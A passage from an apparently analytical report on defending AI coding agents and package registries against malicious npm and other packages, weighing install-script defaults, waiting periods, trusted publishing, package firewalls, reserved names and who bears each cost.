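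One of the four successes is also doubtful. The tool classified the package as malicious for contacting three addresses, but two of them belonged to the sandbox. With only one address, its rules would have rated the package "suspicious". In two of the other attacks, the malicious behaviour appeared only when the tests called the package's functions. A brief trial import is therefore a weak substitute for step 5.

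PromptMink would have been harder to stop than LiteLLM because its outer package was months old and harmless in itself. Step 4 would have blocked the hidden malicious dependency only for its first three days, unless scanners found it in that time. After that, the sandbox would have had to stop it.

### Rules that registries can set

Registries can protect users whose harnesses check nothing. In March 2026, attackers took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a package with more than 100 million weekly downloads, and published versions that installed a malicious dependency. *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8* (Rojas, 2026) describes this attack as part of the pressure that led npm to turn install scripts off by default.

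GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explained that a dependency fetched directly from a Git repository could run code during installation even with scripts disabled. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm version 12 also blocks dependencies from Git repositories and other web addresses unless the user allows them.

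npm skips a blocked script with a warning instead of stopping the install. It keeps the list of approved scripts in the project's own files, where reviewers can see changes to it. But an agent that sets up a copied project may find the attacker's package already approved. A harness could ignore approvals that came with the project until a person confirms them.

Making attestations mandatory, as Paramitha proposes, would stop protection from depending on individual developers, but it would currently block most maintainers from publishing. npm is tightening the rules for stored tokens instead. Since the end of July, tokens that bypass two-factor authentication can no longer add maintainers or change a package's trusted publisher, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). From around January 2027, they also won't be able to publish a release directly.

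Projects that use these tokens will have to switch to trusted publishing or to staged publishing, in which a release stays private until a person approves it with two-factor authentication. Either method prevents an attacker who has only a stolen token from making a release public.

Registries can also reserve names. Blocking the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented would take little work, but new models will invent others. Some honest developers will also want a reserved name, which a registry could release after a person reviews the request.

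Limits on new publishers mainly help against floods of packages. If new RubyGems accounts had been limited to five packages a day, the 2,000 junk packages that arrived over two days in May would have required 200 accounts. Such a limit would inconvenience an honest project that releases dozens of related packages at once, and it wouldn't affect an attacker who needs only one.

### What is in use, and who pays

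Many of the changes on npm and GitHub alter defaults instead of adding options, as InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out. Harness developers have done more to limit where agents can connect than to check what the agents install. GitHub's Copilot coding agent has had restricted internet access by default since at least July 2025, according to GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025). GitHub later let administrators set the list of permitted sites for a whole organisation, as described in its *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026).

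GitHub (2026) also opened a preview of a package firewall on 20 October. Agents and build machines download npm packages through the firewall, which can block packages that are too new, have malware or vulnerability warnings, or lack attestations that earlier releases had. The Hacker News' *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation* (2026) reports that the firewall also checks install scripts. It works only for machines that administrators have configured to use it, so a careful organisation would also block direct connections to npm.

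| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Check before every install | Harness developers, and users who deal with false alarms | Hooks that users can add, but nothing built into the four harnesses tested in June |
| Restricted internet access | Administrators who maintain the list of sites | Default for Copilot's coding agent |
| Package firewall | Companies, through fees after the preview | Preview for GitHub Enterprise Cloud, npm only |
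| Install scripts off | Maintainers whose packages need scripts | Default in npm, pnpm and Bun |
| Waiting period | Users who get new features and some fixes later | Default of one day in pnpm and three in Dependabot, optional in npm |
| Scan before release | The registry | Running on npm |
| Approval of each release | Maintainers | Optional on npm |
| Attestations | Maintainers who have to change how they publish | Optional on npm and PyPI |
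| Reserved names | Registry staff, and newcomers who want those names | npm blocks names that are too similar to existing ones |
| Limits on new publishers | Newcomers | Temporary suspension on RubyGems in May |

Several of these burdens fall on volunteers. The npm change also blocks packages that have to compile a component during installation, and *A reminder about the turning off of npm install scripts*, posted on the forum of the programming tool Node-RED, told add-on developers to look for alternatives. If approving a release takes five minutes, a maintainer who publishes 240 releases a year will spend 20 hours on approvals. The companies whose agents install these packages get much of the benefit, so it would be fairer for them to pay for scanning, audits and help with moving to trusted publishing.

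Trusted publishing also gives a few companies more power. The blogger Robert objects that it works only with the large build platforms and makes the ecosystem's security depend on two providers. GitHub added support for a third build service, CircleCI, in April 2026, but it still owns npm, runs one of the main build platforms and sells the package firewall. A mistaken block or a break-in at GitHub could affect a large part of the JavaScript ecosystem. The firewall lets users request exceptions, but those requests also go through GitHub's system. Registries could reduce this dependence by accepting more build services and publishing their malware warnings for anyone to use.

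The harm these rules do to new packages depends on what they require. A three-day wait delays every release slightly. A rule that requires 10,000 downloads could exclude a package permanently, because it can't gain downloads until people can install it. Approved lists have a similar effect if nobody reviews new requests. If agents everywhere follow such lists, a better package may never replace a famous one. The lemons model predicts this loss of honest newcomers.

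Finally, attackers can test their packages in advance against a widely shared rule. Bagmar and Saraf's hook is open source, so an attacker can try names until one passes, or register a package 30 days before the attack. Both take almost no effort, so the name and age checks are useful mainly against careless attackers and honest mistakes.

Rehearsing an attack helps less against a waiting period. An attacker can test a poisoned release against public scanners, but can't be sure that the real maintainer and every private scanner will miss it for three days. An organisation can add to that uncertainty by running some of its own checks alongside the shared ones, but it will have to maintain them, which small projects can rarely manage.
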